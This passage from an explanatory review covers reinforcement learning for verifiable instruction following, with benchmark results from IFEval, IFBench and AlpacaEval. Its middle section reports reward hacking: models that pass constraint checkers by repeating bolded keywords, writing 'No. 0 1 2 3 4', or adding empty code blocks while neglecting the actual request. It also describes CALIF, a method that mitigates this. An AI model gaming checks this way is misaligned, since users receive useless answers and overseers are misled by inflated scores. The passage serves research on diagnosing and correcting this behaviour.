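The gain on IFBench is good evidence that the model learned something more general than 25 separate tricks, but it was uneven. The score rose from 7.0 to 48.1 on IFBench's rules about words, such as restrictions on which words may follow one another, but only from 45.3 to 53.1 on its counting rules. Models also did worse on IFEval if they had practised a rule only with values outside the test range, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences when the test used 1 to 20. Practice on a wider range that included the test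 values worked at least as well as practice on the test range.

The researchers also compared GRPO with preference training on the same prompts. The preference training used pairs of answers in which one satisfied every constraint and the other broke at least one. Starting from the same model, GRPO scored 89.7 on IFEval and preference training scored 79.7. On IFBench, GRPO scored 30.6 and preference training 29.3. In this comparison, most of GRPO's advantage was on the familiar rules in IFEval.

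*VerIF* (2025) found similar transfer after training on only five broad types of constraint, with programs checking some constraints and a language model judging others. Scores improved on most constraint types in IFEval, with larger gains on those covered in training. The IFEval score was 84.5 with both kinds of check, 76.2 without the programs and 74.7 without the judge.

These results support weak control as an explanation, since training raises compliance without changing how the model produces text or giving it a reminder. The evidence would be stronger if the model had been asked to restate the rules before and after training, because some of the improvement on unusual rules may come from the model understanding them better.

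### Passing the check without answering the request

A verifier doesn't check whether the text performs the task the user asked for. After training, Pyatkin and colleagues' model received a maths problem about a flower shop's profits. The prompt also required at least 972 words, several keywords, five uses of "interview" and six highlighted sections. The model repeated the keywords in bold, over and over. The table shows Tülu 3's loss in general answer quality, as measured by AlpacaEval.

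| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Verifier reward | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Verifier and quality reward | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

For the last row, the researchers added a bonus if a second model rated the answer highly and a penalty if it did not. This restored most of the lost quality but removed about three quarters of the gain on IFBench.

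*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, published in October 2026, finds the same problem in leading models. In one example, DeepSeek V4 Pro had to include exactly five numbers in its answer. It wrote "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and passed. Three judges gave this answer 2.0 out of 10 for how well it served the request, and gave the model's answer 9.3 when the same request came without the constraint.

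Models with higher IFBench scores tended to give lower-quality answers, so some high scores on that benchmark overstate how useful the models are. But part of the drop in quality is unavoidable. A summary in which each word must begin with the next letter of the alphabet will be worse than an ordinary one, and the judges did not allow for such difficulties when they rated the answers.

Vasileva found another shortcut, in which models met a rule requiring code blocks by including empty ones. The blocks were empty in 82.4% of the responses that passed the rule, including every passing response from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The benchmark can't show whether training on verifiers caused this.

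The October study directly tested the effect of training in five setups, using small Qwen3 models with and without reasoning and Tülu 3 8B. With a verifier as the only reward, the average IFBench score rose from 27.0 to 44.9, while the quality rating fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. Where answers failed before training and passed afterwards, quality fell by about two points. Qwen3-1.7B's answers shrank from 485 tokens to 152.

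Applied to a whole response, the ideal writer's formula combines the response's compliance and its likelihood as an answer to the request alone. The verifier rewards only compliance, so a string of keywords can earn full reward even though it is a very unlikely answer.

Adding a reward for likely answers led Qwen3-1.7B to repeat itself, because repetitive text is easy to predict. Its answers grew to 1,677 tokens while their quality fell by half. The study's method, CALIF, limits the reward to a range. Before training, the original model writes one answer with the constraints and one without, and CALIF calculates each answer's average log-probability per token, given only the request. During training, a response that satisfies at least one constraint gets a small bonus if its own average lies between these two values. A response above the upper value gets no bonus, even if it complies.

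With CALIF, the average IFBench score rose to 34.6 and quality stayed at 4.6. This gain was less than half of the gain from training on the verifier alone, but it carried over better to other tests. On three benchmarks that also judge content and style, models trained with CALIF beat the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while models trained on the verifier alone did so in 14. Training on the verifier alone had taught the models to pass checks like those in training, often by following the user's other instructions less well.
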